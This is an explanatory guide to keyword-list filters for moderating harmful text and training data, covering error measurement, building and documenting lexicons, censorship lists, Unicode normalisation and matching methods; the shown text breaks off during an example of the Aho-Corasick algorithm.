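# Word-list filters for harmful text, and lists that load at runtime

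## What a word-list filter is and how its errors are counted

A word-list filter is a program that compares text with a prepared list of words, phrases and patterns, and acts when it finds a match. The action can range from blocking the text to recording the match in a log. The list is called the lexicon. Each entry in it consists of a word, phrase or pattern, along with the category, action and conditions that the operator has attached to it. A hit is a place in a text where an entry matches. *Toxic keyword lists and filters in 2025, the definitive guide* (2025), by Sightengine, a company that sells moderation software, describes such lists as the oldest and most straightforward way to moderate text automatically.

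Most people encounter these filters in user posts and chat. On the chat service Discord, for instance, a rule can run whenever a member sends or edits a message or changes a profile, according to Discord's *Auto Moderation*. Developers who build on language models apply the same kind of filter to users' prompts and the model's answers. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* documents a filter that covers both for models on Amazon's Bedrock service.

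Developers also use word-list filters on training data, running a list over a huge collection of web pages and dropping any page that contains a match. According to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of such filters, the ones for C4 (a large corpus of web text) and T5 (a language model trained on it) used a lexicon of sexual vocabulary from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. The list has 403 items, and Shutterstock uses it to clean up search suggestions and image recommendations, as Sightengine notes. Errors at this stage are the hardest to notice, because nobody complains about a web page missing from a training set the way a seller complains about a missing advert.

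### From text to action

Take a marketplace where people sell spare tickets to one another, and whose rules forbid asking more than the face value, the price printed on the ticket. The operator writes a list of five entries:

- scalp
- resale
- above face value
- markup
- highest bidder

"Resale" is a doubtful word to list, since the site exists for resale at face value. Suppose a seller posts, "Two for Friday, ABOVE FACE VALUE, no timewasters." The message then goes through four steps.

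The first is normalisation, which converts text to a standard form so that trivial differences do not hide a match. Here it changes capitals to small letters. Real products normalise to different degrees. In Salesforce's *KeywordList*, which covers moderation on customer community sites, the filter ignores only capitalisation and trailing punctuation. In Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails*, the operator chooses whether case matters for each keyword. One sample entry matches "CONFIDENTIAL" only in capitals, presumably to catch the stamp on a document and not the ordinary adjective.

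The program then looks for each entry in the normalised text. It finds "above face value", so there is one hit. An easily overlooked setting determines what counts as a match. On Discord, the plain keyword "cat" matches only the separate word, while the same keyword with an asterisk on each side matches anywhere, including inside "location" and "education". The marketplace uses the looser setting, which causes errors described below.

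The decision is whether a message's hits are enough to flag it. In the simplest filters, such as the marketplace's, any hit is enough. Other filters add conditions. Discord lets the operator keep an allow list of phrases that should not trigger a rule, and exempt up to 20 roles and 50 channels from the rule so that moderators can discuss a forbidden word without triggering it.

Last comes the action. The common ones are these:

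- **Block.** The text does not appear, or the request does not go through. Discord can show the sender an explanation of up to 150 characters.
- **Mask.** The matched words disappear behind asterisks and the rest goes ahead. Cloudera offers this for things like access keys.
- **Send to review.** A person looks at the message and decides.
- **Log.** The hit goes on record and nothing else happens. AWS has a setting of this kind, which returns the detection and takes no action, and the operator can choose it for prompts and for responses separately.

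The choice of action determines how much harm a mistake does. A wrong log entry wastes a few seconds of somebody's time, while a wrong block loses a seller a sale. Some actions are also useless for some policies. If the marketplace masks "above face value" in the advert, the advert is still up, and a buyer who sees the price can work out what the masked words said.

### Hits, false alarms and misses

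Four messages show what the marketplace's list does well and badly.

| Message | Matching entry | Breaks the rule? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two for Friday, above face value" | above face value | Yes | Correct hit |
| "Swap my ticket for a scalpel set?" | scalp, inside "scalpel" | No | Substring error |
| "Spa day ticket, includes a scalp massage" | scalp | No | Error of sense |
| "two spare seats, make it worth my while" | none | Yes | Miss |

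The false match on "scalpel" is the easy one to fix, because the operator can tell the program to match "scalp" only as a whole word. But the filter will then miss "scalping" and "scalpers", which it had flagged correctly, unless somebody adds them as separate entries.

The filter still flags "scalp massage" after any such repair, because "scalp" is on the list and appears in the text, though in a different sense. The operator can put "scalp massage" on an allow list, but the filter will still flag similar phrases, such as "scalp treatment" and "dry scalp". Sightengine describes a related error, in which the word has the listed sense but its use is innocent. If someone writes that a colleague called them an idiot at work, the filter flags the person reporting the insult.

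The message about spare seats is the worst case because its words are all ordinary and none is on the list, yet any reader who knows the site understands that the seller wants extra money. It is an example of implicit content, which is text that breaks a policy through its meaning without using any listed term. The operator could add "worth my while" to the list, but sellers can always phrase the request another way. How much implicit content real filters miss is a large, separate subject.

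### Precision and recall

Single examples prove little about a filter, because anyone can find one like the scalpel. An operator needs to count the filter's errors. Suppose 10,000 messages pass through the marketplace in a week, and 200 of them break the rule. The list flags 150 messages, of which 90 are violations.

| | Breaks the rule | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 60 | 150 |
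| Not flagged | 110 | 9,740 | 9,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that do violate the policy:

precision = 90 / 150 = 60%

Recall is the share of violating texts that the filter flags:

recall = 90 / 200 = 45%

In plain terms, 60 sellers who did nothing wrong had their messages flagged, and 110 who broke the rule got through.

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter handled correctly. When violations are rare, it mostly measures how rare they are. Here it is (90 + 9,740) / 10,000, or 98.3%, but a filter with an empty list would score 98%. An operator should distrust any filter that comes with only an accuracy figure.

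Precision depends on how common violations are as well as on the list. On a site where only 20 messages in 10,000 break the rule, the same five entries would flag 9 violations and about 61 innocent messages, assuming they still catch 45% of violations and raise false alarms on innocent messages at the same rate. Precision would drop from 60% to about 13% with no change to the list. An operator therefore can't learn much from a vendor's precision figure without knowing what traffic it came from.

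The two measures also pull against each other. Broad entries catch more violations and more bystanders, and in the limit a filter that flags everything has perfect recall and, on this marketplace, a precision of 2%. Where to settle depends on what each error costs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour, went a long way towards recall. Its researchers wanted to remove stories and essays in which intelligent machines turn on people, and wrote a list by hand with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". They labelled 529 documents, 230 of which were of the unwanted kind, and set out to catch all 230 while discarding less than 10% of the training data. The finished list also swept up technical documents about software, biology and military matters. For training data that may be a fair price, because there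 is a great deal of other text. A marketplace that took down a tenth of its listings would soon have no sellers. (Full recall on the documents that guided the writing of a list is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since the next document may use other words.)

Recall takes much more work to measure than precision. Somebody can measure precision by reading the 150 flagged messages, but measuring recall requires looking through the 9,850 that the filter let pass, or a random sample of them. A sample of a thousand would contain only about eleven violations. Operators often skip this step, and then know only about the errors that people complain about. Guessing does not work well either. In surveys and interviews for *ModSandbox* (2023), a main difficulty for moderators on the discussion site Reddit was that they could not estimate in advance what a new rule would do.

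### Lists and classifiers

The usual alternative to a word list is a classifier, a trained model that scores a whole text instead of looking up terms. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes one that scores a developer's text or images, and the developer uses the scores to filter the content or pass it to a reviewer. Because a classifier learns from labelled examples in context, it may be able to tell a scalp massage from a scalped ticket, and to recognise that "worth my while" is about money. Classifiers can still make large errors. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) tested Hate-BERT, a language model further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, on a set of web pages and found a precision of 0.63 and a recall of only 0.29. After more training on pages from the same collection, the model reached 0.85 and 0.78. The paper labelled the pages automatically, so both results measure agreement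 with its labelling method. Classifiers also differ in what they flag as harmful. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), which compared filters for training data, found that Profanity Check flagged nearly every sentence that Perspective API did, but the reverse did not hold. Choosing a classifier therefore means choosing a definition of harm, as writing a list does, though a list can be read directly.

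Lists are still used partly because they are fast and cheap. Ordinary software can look up a few thousand strings in very little time, and Cloudera advertises that its rules need no call to a language model. The cost argument is weaker now that OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, but calling an outside service still takes time and sends users' text to another company.

Predictability probably matters more. The same text and the same list always give the same result, and an operator who adds an entry knows exactly which strings it will catch, though not how many innocent messages contain them. Lists are also quick to change. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service lets customers add their own lists to its classifiers, and Microsoft says that edits usually take effect within five minutes. To teach a classifier that "wristband" has become this summer's code word for an overpriced ticket,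 an operator has to collect examples and train it again.

A word-list filter can also show the reason for each decision. Microsoft's service returns list matches and classifier results in the same response. A list match includes the name of the list and the entry that matched, while a classifier result includes a category and a severity number. If the marketplace tells a seller only "your message scored 4", the seller has nothing specific to dispute, but a seller who is told "your message contains 'above face value'" can reword the message or argue.

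Reddit is the best-known operator now trying to move away from lists. Its volunteer moderators have long relied on AutoModerator, a tool that looks for words and patterns. IBTimes UK's *Reddit Unveils AI-Powered Moderation Tools To Help Enforce Rules* reports that chief executive Steve Huffman called it "heavily dependent on brittle keyword matching". In August 2026, after tests in more than 700 communities, the company opened Rules Hub to all new ones. Rules Hub uses a language model to judge whether a post goes against the intent of a rule written in plain prose. Moderators can try a rule on old posts and inspect logs to see why the system acted, according to Android Authority, so lists lose some of their advantage in giving reasons. Reddit has promised to leave existing enforcement set-ups alone until it has proven the replacements with moderators, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s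 new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026).

There is also some evidence that matching words works better than critics of lists suppose. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues extracted tables of expressions from records of what Reddit moderators had removed, and gave each expression a score for how strongly it was associated with removal. These tables roughly matched the performance of neural moderation models. They are very different from a list of five entries that somebody typed in, though, because the scores came from past moderation decisions, which a new marketplace does not have.

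### The list that is actually running

So far the marketplace has had one list, but most deployed filters have at least two. The base list is the lexicon shipped with the software. An overlay is a second list that the software loads at startup or while running. It can add entries to the base list, remove entries from it or replace it. The effective list is the one the filter uses after the software combines the two. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service is a simple example. Microsoft supplies a prebuilt list of English profanity, customers write their own lists, and an operator switches lists on separately for input and output.

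If the marketplace loads an overlay with the single entry "wristband" for the festival season, its effective list may have six entries or one, depending on the merge rule, which sets how the lists are combined. Either way, the 60% and the 45% were counted on the original five entries, so the new list needs a fresh count. The figures can also go out of date when someone other than the operator changes the list. AWS updates its managed profanity list continually, so a customer who measured the filter in spring may be running a different one by autumn.

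## Choosing and recording the terms

One person thought up the ticket marketplace's five entries, which missed 110 of the 200 violations in a week. No word list would have caught all 110, but some probably contained telling words that the operator had not thought of. A more careful operator first writes down the rule, then collects terms from people and records, expands the collection, and checks every candidate against real messages before switching it on.

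### Writing the category first

A category is the part of the policy that an entry enforces. The marketplace's could read:

> Overpricing: the sender offers or asks to trade a ticket for more than its printed price, including by auction or by making the buyer pay for something else as well. Complaints about touts and questions about this rule do not count.

With two sentences like these, reviewers don't have to repeat the same arguments for every candidate term. "Resale" comes off the list, and "highest bidder" stays because the definition covers auctions. Without the second sentence, if a buyer writes "some scalper wanted double", one reviewer might count the hit as correct and another as a false alarm, and a precision figure based on both reviewers' labels would mean very little.

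### Collecting seed terms

Seeds are the terms that somebody can vouch for before the list is expanded. Experts are the quickest source. A box-office manager can probably list a dozen ways of hinting at a higher price in a dozen minutes, but experts, like the operator, can miss terms that don't come to mind. *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China*, by Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, describes this problem for researchers who study censorship by guessing forbidden words and testing them. These researchers can find only words that they already expected a censor to choose.

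Regular buyers see the adverts every day and know phrases that the staff do not. With abusive language, another reason to ask the people affected is that a word can be an insult from one speaker and ordinary talk from another. Dodge and colleagues make this point about reclaimed slurs in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

User reports and removed posts supply the words that sellers typed. But if the old list found most of the removed posts, counting their words will mostly reproduce that list. The operator should separate out the posts that a buyer reported or a moderator found without the list, and look for new terms in those.

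Researchers can collect terms in rounds. For *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) needed examples of videos harmful to teenagers from the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai. They browsed the apps' recommendations, noted keywords that recurred in the harmful videos, and kept expanding the set until further rounds added little. They then used the keywords to steer simulated teenage accounts towards more such videos, which people labelled. In the main study, 11% of the harmful videos used camouflaged wording, such as a harmless-sounding name for a dangerous practice, which is hard to think up without seeing real examples.

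### Expanding the list

Word counts are the most useful way to expand the seeds. Suppose moderators have sorted 5,500 old messages by hand into 500 that broke the rule and 5,000 that did not. "Wristband" appears in 24 of the violating messages and 20 of the innocent ones. The counts are close, but there are ten times as many innocent messages, so the word is far more typical of violations. The smoothed log-odds ratio puts a number on this:

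score = ln[(a + 0.5) / (A − a + 0.5)] − ln[(b + 0.5) / (B − b + 0.5)]

Here a is the number of violating messages that contain the term and A is the number of violating messages in all. The letters b and B stand for the same counts among innocent messages, and ln is the natural logarithm. A score near zero means that the term is about equally common in both. For "wristband":

score = ln(24.5 / 476.5) − ln(20.5 / 4,980.5) = −2.968 + 5.493 = 2.525

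The odds of finding "wristband" in a violating message are about 12 times the odds of finding it in an innocent one, since e^2.525 is about 12.

The added halves are the smoothing. Suppose the misspelling "tikcet" appears in two violating messages and no innocent ones. Without smoothing its score would be infinite. With smoothing it is 3.9, which is still higher than the score for "wristband" and rests on two messages, perhaps from the same careless seller. The remedy is to divide each score by its standard error:

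standard error = √[1/(a + 0.5) + 1/(A − a + 0.5) + 1/(b + 0.5) + 1/(B − b + 0.5)]

This comes to 0.30 for "wristband" and 1.55 for "tikcet". The ratios are 8.3 and 2.5, so "wristband" moves well ahead. A ratio above 2 is weak evidence by itself, because among 20,000 different words, hundreds could exceed 2 by chance. The ranking is best for deciding which words to read about first.

A term with a high score can also have low precision. In an ordinary week, the marketplace has 200 violations among 10,000 messages. If "wristband" kept the same rates, it would appear in about 10 violating messages and 39 innocent ones, so its precision as a bare entry would be about 20%.

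Counting finds only words that are already in the sorted messages, but embeddings can find others. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a word, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The nearest neighbours of "markup" might include "surcharge" and "premium", and quite possibly "discount", because opposites appear in the same kinds of sentence. The operator can also give a language model the category's definition and ask for slang, abbreviations and misspellings. Some suggestions will be phrases no seller has ever typed, so it is worth searching the archive for each one before adding it.

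A single name or date can have many variants. Crandall and colleagues found lists that gave the name of the disgraced politician Bo Xilai in several combinations of characters. References to 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre, included "May 35th", "March 96th" and "32x2", which equals 64, or 6/4.

### Checking each candidate

For each candidate term, someone should read a random sample of the messages that contain it, then accept the term, reject it or attach a condition. The sample has to come from ordinary traffic, because removed posts contain hardly any innocent uses.

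This check would immediately catch the worst entries. TOM-Skype, the Chinese version of the chat program Skype, had "Internet" and "Chinese person" on a list of words that triggered surveillance of a message. Crandall and colleagues thought these words were too broad to be useful for routine surveillance, and suspected that the company was either overzealous or applying some further test. An entry can also look foolish just because the reader doesn't know where it applies. Sina UC, another Chinese chat program, listed "system" and "chat", but it used that list to screen usernames, and blocking those words may have stopped people from posing as staff.

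Adding a condition can make a poor entry useful. For example, an operator could use three months of messages to compare the bare word "scalp" with a version that matches only when "ticket" appears within five words of it.

| Entry | Hits | Violating | Innocent | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "scalp" | 400 | 30 | 370 | 7.5% |
| "scalp" within five words of "ticket" | 35 | 28 | 7 | 80% |

The condition misses two real violations but prevents 363 false alarms on innocent messages. Dropping it would add about 180 false alarms for each extra violation caught. If a hit blocks the message, keeping the condition is an easy decision for the marketplace. If a hit is only logged, an investigator looking for professional touts might still prefer the bare word.

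The 80% comes from only 35 hits, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 64% and 90%. The 80% is probably also too high if the operator tried several distances and kept the one that did best on these messages, so the entry needs another count on new ones. The condition can also miss sellers on a site that sells only tickets, because they have little need to write the word "ticket".

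### The entry record

A plain text file with one word per line can't store any of this information, so each entry needs a record. Nine fields are enough for most purposes.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | scalp | The string the filter looks for |
| Language | English | Limits the entry to texts where the word has this meaning |
| Category | Overpricing | Ties the entry to a written rule |
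| Severity | 2 of 3 | Sets the action, here sending the message to review |
| Condition | "ticket" within five words | Narrows the entry to the intended sense |
| Exceptions | "scalp massage", "scalp treatment" | Lets known innocent phrases through |
| Source | Moderator, from reported posts | Shows whom to ask about the entry |
| Date added | 5 October 2026 | Links the entry to changes in the error counts |
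| Review date | 5 April 2027 | Forces somebody to look at it again |

The language field prevents a common kind of false alarm. "Gift" is a present in English and poison in German, so a German safety list would flag harmless text on an English gift shop's site. China's standard for AI training data, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), requires developers to build separate tools, such as keyword libraries and classifiers, for each language in the data. For text, it also calls for a library of ambiguous relations alongside the keywords.

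Each entry should record a severity level, and a separate setting should assign an action to each level. If level 2 entries are sent to review, a short-staffed marketplace can change that action in one place instead of editing hundreds of entries.

People tend not to record a term's source and dates, and later find they need them. *Asia Chats* (2014), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes an update to the list that the messaging app LINE used for accounts with Chinese phone numbers. The company deleted 147 terms about the Bo Xilai scandal, kept two others and added ten. The researchers could see no difference in kind between the deleted terms and the twelve on the new list. LINE's staff may have known the reason for the change, but their successors would have to guess it unless someone had written it down.

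A review date is especially useful for slang. "Wristband" may be a code word during one festival season and return to its ordinary meaning by November. Storing the counts from the last review also helps the next reviewer check whether the 80% figure is still accurate.

### Public lists and their limits

For some categories, it makes sense for an operator starting from nothing to use a ready-made list, because few operators could or should collect the terms themselves. The non-profit Thorn offers one for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to Thorn's *Introducing the CSAM Keyword Hub* (2024), the list holds more than 37,000 words and phrases in several languages, which large platforms contributed. Access is free, but platforms have to apply for it.

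Thorn's experts defined five tiers of actionability, and machine-learning models then sorted the keywords into them by how likely each keyword is to lead to a real policy violation. Platforms can switch sets of terms on and off, so a chat service might begin with the most actionable tier and add others as its reviewers have time. Thorn says that a match still needs investigation for context, and that companies training classifiers should not use the lists as their only input.

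HurtLex is a public lexicon of offensive words that researchers can download. Elisa Bassignana, Valerio Basile and Viviana Patti built it from the linguist Tullio De Mauro's collection of hurtful Italian words and extended it, largely automatically, to more than 50 languages. Its categories include animals and plants, since people use the names of both as insults. A filter that blocked every such noun would block ordinary posts on a farming forum, so an operator has to choose categories and read their entries before using them.

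The best-studied case of a borrowed list causing problems is the filter for the web corpus C4, which used Shutterstock's list for cleaning up search suggestions. A broad list does little harm in search suggestions, since a user who misses one only has to type a few more characters. C4's filter deleted a whole page because of one listed word, which is a much greater loss.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the list. They sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents by topic into 50 clusters. Sixteen clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

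They also asked whose writing had gone. A model that estimates which variety of English a text is in gave these results:

| Variety of English | Share of documents the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Some of this gap may come from the model used to identify varieties of English, which learned them from 60 million tweets. If a reclaimed slur makes the model more likely to label text as African American English, and the blocklist contains the same slur, the two measurements are not independent. This seems unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold difference, but it could exaggerate it.

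The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of that small sample was therefore text the filter was meant to remove, but the rest included pages about same-sex marriage and dating. They advised against using any blocklist when building a corpus from the web.

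Developers have followed that advice only in part. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR 22.01, another collection of web text, whose developers based their adult-content filter on a list of web addresses. The list, normally used to control internet access in schools, has about 3.7 million adult entries. Both people and automated systems contribute entries, and the list is updated two or three times a week. A filter based on addresses won't flag a medical page on an ordinary site because of its words, but it can flag an innocent page on a social network that also hosts adult material. Developers still use word lists to filter training data, such as the handwritten one in *Alignment Pretraining*, and China's standards include keywords among the accepted methods for filtering it.

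### China's keyword-library standard

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is China's current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, and took effect on 1 November 2025. An appendix describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. The library should cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which range from incitement to subvert the state to pornography, and each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine are forms of discrimination, and each needs at least 100.

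Those minimums add up to 2,500, so a provider can choose where to put the other 7,500.

The appendix is "for reference", so its figures carry less force than the main text's requirements. The main text requires a provider to check what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means, and to filter all training data before use. If a model runs on the user's own device, the provider must review its output with keyword libraries or similar technology, and update the library regularly when the device is online. None of these clauses specifies how large a keyword list must be. However, according to the introduction, the standard supports the official filing and testing of services that can shape public opinion, so a provider that wants a smooth assessment has good reason to meet the appendix's numbers.

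Size is a poor measure of a list's quality. Three spellings of one politician's name count as three keywords, so a provider could reach 10,000 with variants alone. The appendix sets no precision or recall requirements for the library. It does require a test for excessive caution, which uses a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer and allows it to refuse no more than 5% of them. An assessor would learn more from a similar test of the keyword library than from its length.

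The rules for checking training data also suggest that the drafters expected automated checks to miss some violations. At least 96% of a sample must be free of the listed risks when people read it, and at least 98% when it is checked with keywords or classifiers. The second threshold is presumably higher because missed violations make the data look cleaner than it is.

### How differently two builders choose

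Two developers with the same task may write very different lists. Between April 2011 and January 2013, Crandall and colleagues collected the lists that the programs TOM-Skype and Sina UC downloaded from their companies' servers. Both companies operated under the same Chinese rules on forbidden content, but only 138 of the 4,256 different terms in the 88 lists (3.2%) appeared in both programs' lists.

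The researchers translated every term and sorted them into 61 categories. The two companies had clearly worried about similar subjects, and the shared terms alone fell into 29 categories. But their emphasis differed. TOM-Skype's lists referred to all 21 events the researchers had identified, while Sina UC's referred to only eight, though they had 190 terms for Tiananmen Square. Citizen Lab's *China Chats* (2013) concludes that the authorities probably gave companies general guidelines and let them choose the words.

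LINE's list also has little overlap with those of the other two programs. Citizen Lab found 98 of LINE's 535 terms, or 18%, on at least one of the other lists. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.2%, because it is a share of LINE's own list, while the 3.2% is a share of all the terms that either of the other programs used. Measured the second way, LINE's overlap with the other two is about 2%.

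These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement. They count only identical strings, so two companies that listed different spellings of the same name would show no overlap. The lists also served different purposes, such as screening usernames or blocking web links. Even so, any one company's list clearly contained only a small part of what a company in its position might have listed.

The marketplace can estimate how many terms its list lacks by having two moderators write overpricing lists without conferring, then counting the terms that appear on both. Suppose the first moderator lists 40 terms, the second lists 50, and 10 appear on both. The first has found a fifth of the second's terms. If the first has also found a fifth of all the terms in use, there are about 200, and the merged list of 80 lacks about 120. Both estimates are probably too low, because both moderators will have thought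 of the obvious terms, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

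## Matching the list against text

Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all the world's writing, gives each character a number called a code point. Computers compare text by these numbers, so two strings match only if their code points are the same. A word can look like "scalp" to a reader but contain different code points, and a filter with "scalp" on its list would then miss it. Filters therefore normalise text before comparing it.

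### Normalising in four steps

Suppose a seller writes "SCALP" with the wide S used in Japanese typesetting, a Cyrillic letter in place of the C, and an invisible zero-width space after that letter. Four steps turn this into the listed word.

| After this step | Characters | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (original) | Ｓ, Cyrillic С, [invisible], A, L, P | |
| Compatibility form | S, Cyrillic С, [invisible], A, L, P | The wide S becomes an ordinary one |
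| Case folding | s, Cyrillic с, [invisible], a, l, p | Capitals become small letters |
| Removing invisible characters | s, Cyrillic с, a, l, p | The zero-width space goes |
| Replacing look-alikes | s, c, a, l, p | The Cyrillic letter becomes a Latin one |

The compatibility form NFKC is one of four normalisation forms that Unicode defines. The milder forms only unify different encodings of the same character, such as "Ç" as one code point or as a C followed by a separate cedilla. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), NFKC also replaces joined letters, superscripts and width variants with their plain equivalents. Japanese filters badly need this because a seller can type "ダフ屋" (ticket tout) in half-width characters as "ﾀﾞﾌ屋", where the first syllable takes two code points instead of one. NFKC gives the same string for both.

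NFKC also damages numbers. In an example from *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft by the web standards body W3C, "8½" becomes "81/2". A marketplace rule that compares the asking price with the face value could then interpret eight and a half pounds as 81. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, and W3C advises against using it in most web formats. The risk is smaller for a filter, which can match on a normalized copy and keep the original, but price rules should use the original text.

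Case folding makes capitals and small letters equal for comparison. In Greek, it also turns "ς", the small sigma used at the end of a word, into "σ", the form used elsewhere, which ordinary lowercasing does not do. Case rules differ between languages. Turkish has a dotted i and a dotless ı, and the capital of the dotless letter is I. UnicodeFYI's *Case Folding* explains that the default rules turn "KISA", Turkish for "short", into "kisa", which no longer matches "kısa", the same word in small letters. Special rules for Turkish fix this, but they would turn an English "TICKET" into "tıcket", so the program has to know the language of the message.

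The order of case folding and normalisation also matters. Some sellers write words in their adverts with Unicode's mathematical bold letters, such as "𝐒𝐂𝐀𝐋𝐏". Unicode's case rules don't link these capitals to the bold small letters, so folding leaves them unchanged. NFKC then converts them to "SCALP", which doesn't match the entry "scalp". Folding again after NFKC fixes this. For a similar reason, W3C says that a program comparing text in compatibility form must fold and normalise twice.

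NFKC leaves many invisible characters in place, including the zero-width space and the soft hyphen, which shows only where a line breaks. Deleting them rejoins words that someone split on purpose or a web page split by accident. In Persian, however, a zero-width non-joiner can be the only difference between two words, such as "تنها" ("alone") and "تن‌ها" ("bodies"). After deletion, an entry for either word matches both.

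The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, handles look-alike characters by defining a "skeleton" for any string. To compute it for text that runs from left to right, a program splits accented letters into letter and accent, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with the representative of its look-alike group, and splits accented letters again. Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are identical. Cyrillic "с" has the representative Latin "c", so a word disguised with the Cyrillic letter has the same skeleton as the plain word.

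This step causes the most false alarms. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, has the skeleton "cop", so an English entry "cop" would match it. The Consortium warns that tests for look-alikes across scripts are likely to flag many legitimate strings. An operator can limit the step to words that mix scripts, which avoids flagging ordinary Russian, but then a word spelled entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, such as the standard's example "scope", gets through. If a message matches only through a skeleton, it is probably best to send it to review rather than block it.

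The look-alike table is also a poor substitute for NFKC. The two disagree on 31 characters, according to the developer paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The old long s, "ſ", becomes "s" under NFKC and "f" in the look-alike table. Neither step repairs "sc4lp", which needs its own table of digits that stand for letters. How much altered spelling lowers recall in practice has to be measured.

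### Entries that can never match

Whatever the program does to the text, it must also do to the list. If it doesn't, some entries stop working altogether.

| Entry as stored | The same words in a message, after normalisation | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Scalp | scalp | The entry has a capital |
| ﾀﾞﾌ屋 | ダフ屋 | The entry is in half-width characters |
| 1.5x face value | l.5x face value | The look-alike step turns the digit 1 into the letter l |

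*Unicode Security Mechanisms* has a category for characters that cannot occur in NFKC text. If a filter normalises messages to NFKC, a list entry containing one of these characters can never match. The software still loads the entry without an error, so the operator gets no warning. An easy test is to run each entry through the filter as if it were a message and check that it matches itself.

Matching can fail even when the same code processes the list and the text. The Consortium keeps NFKC stable between Unicode versions for characters that both versions contain, but skeletons can change, so an operator who stores them must recompute them after an upgrade. Text that arrives in pieces, such as a language model's answer, can also cause mismatches, because joining two normalised strings can produce one that is not normalised. This happens, for instance, when a piece begins with an accent that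 belongs to the letter before it.

Patterns are an exception to the rule. In a regular expression, the notation for text patterns, "\S" stands for any character except a space and "\s" for a space, so lowercasing the pattern would turn "\S" into its opposite. The operator should leave the pattern as it is and switch on the engine's option to ignore case.

### Four ways to match a word

After normalisation, the program still needs to know how much of a word an entry must cover. Here are the common choices for "scalp".

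| Mode | "scalp" | "scalpel" | "scalping" | "scalpers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substring | Match | False match | Match | Match |
| Whole word | Match | No match | Missed | Missed |
| Stemmed | Match | No match | Match | Missed |
| Regular expression | Match | No match | Match | Match |

Substring matching finds a listed word's letters anywhere in the text, including inside longer words. Its best-known failure is the Scunthorpe problem. In 1996 America Online's filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the second to fifth letters of the name spell an obscenity. Short entries cause most such errors, since a four-letter string appears in far more words than a ten-letter one.

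Whole-word matching requires a word boundary on each side of the match. The Unicode Consortium's default rules put a boundary at a hyphen, because people who search for a word expect to find it inside a hyphenated compound. They put no boundary between a letter and an adjacent underscore or digit. The entry "resale" therefore matches "no-resale ticket", which probably comes from a seller who is following the ticket rules, but misses "ticket_resale" and "resale4u".

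A stemmer reduces words to a common stem before the filter compares them. The original Porter stemmer, which is widely used for English, reduces "scalping" and "scalped" to "scalp" and leaves "scalpel" whole. It also leaves "scalper" whole, because it removes "-er" only from longer stems. Stemming can also merge unrelated words. The Porter stemmer turns both "generous" and "general" into "gener", so a stemmed entry for "generous offers" would also flag "general offers".

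With a regular expression, the operator spells out the acceptable endings:

`\bscalp(s|ed|ing|ers?)?\b`

Each "\b" marks a word boundary, and the brackets hold optional endings. This pattern gives the best results in the table, but writing and checking one for each entry is hard to justify when the list has thousands. Whole-word matching, with inflected forms listed separately, is a sensible default.

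### Scripts without spaces

Whole-word matching requires finding where words begin and end. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, and Vietnamese puts them between syllables, according to Microsoft's guidance on text boundaries. Unicode's default rules put a boundary on both sides of every Chinese character, so whole-word matching finds a Chinese entry even inside a longer word, as substring matching does.

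The entry "高价" (high price) matches inside the harmless phrase "最高价格" (maximum price), because the last character of "最高" (maximum) and the first of "价格" (price) spell the entry. The filter therefore flags a seller who writes that the maximum price is face value. Korean does have spaces, but grammatical endings attach directly to nouns, so a whole-word search for "암표" (touted ticket) misses "암표를", the same noun marked as an object.

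The usual fix is a segmenter, a program that uses a dictionary or a trained model to divide text into words. It would separate "最高" from "价格" and prevent the false match. But a segmenter may split new slang or code words that aren't in its dictionary, and the filter then misses them. An operator can instead keep substring matching and list longer phrases, or add "最高价格" as an exception.

### Searching for every entry at once

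Searching a message for one entry at a time would take 37,000 searches per message with Thorn's list of 37,000 keywords. *Efficient String Matching* (Aho and Corasick, 1975) describes a way to find all entries in a single pass through the text. Aho and Corasick had developed the method to speed up a library's search program.

Take the entries "sale", "resale" and "scalp". The program first arranges them in a tree, in which entries that begin alike share a branch:

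```
start ─┬─ s ─┬─ a ─ l ─ e            sale
       │     └─ c ─ a ─ l ─ p        scalp
       └─ r ─ e ─ s ─ a ─ l ─ e      resale
```

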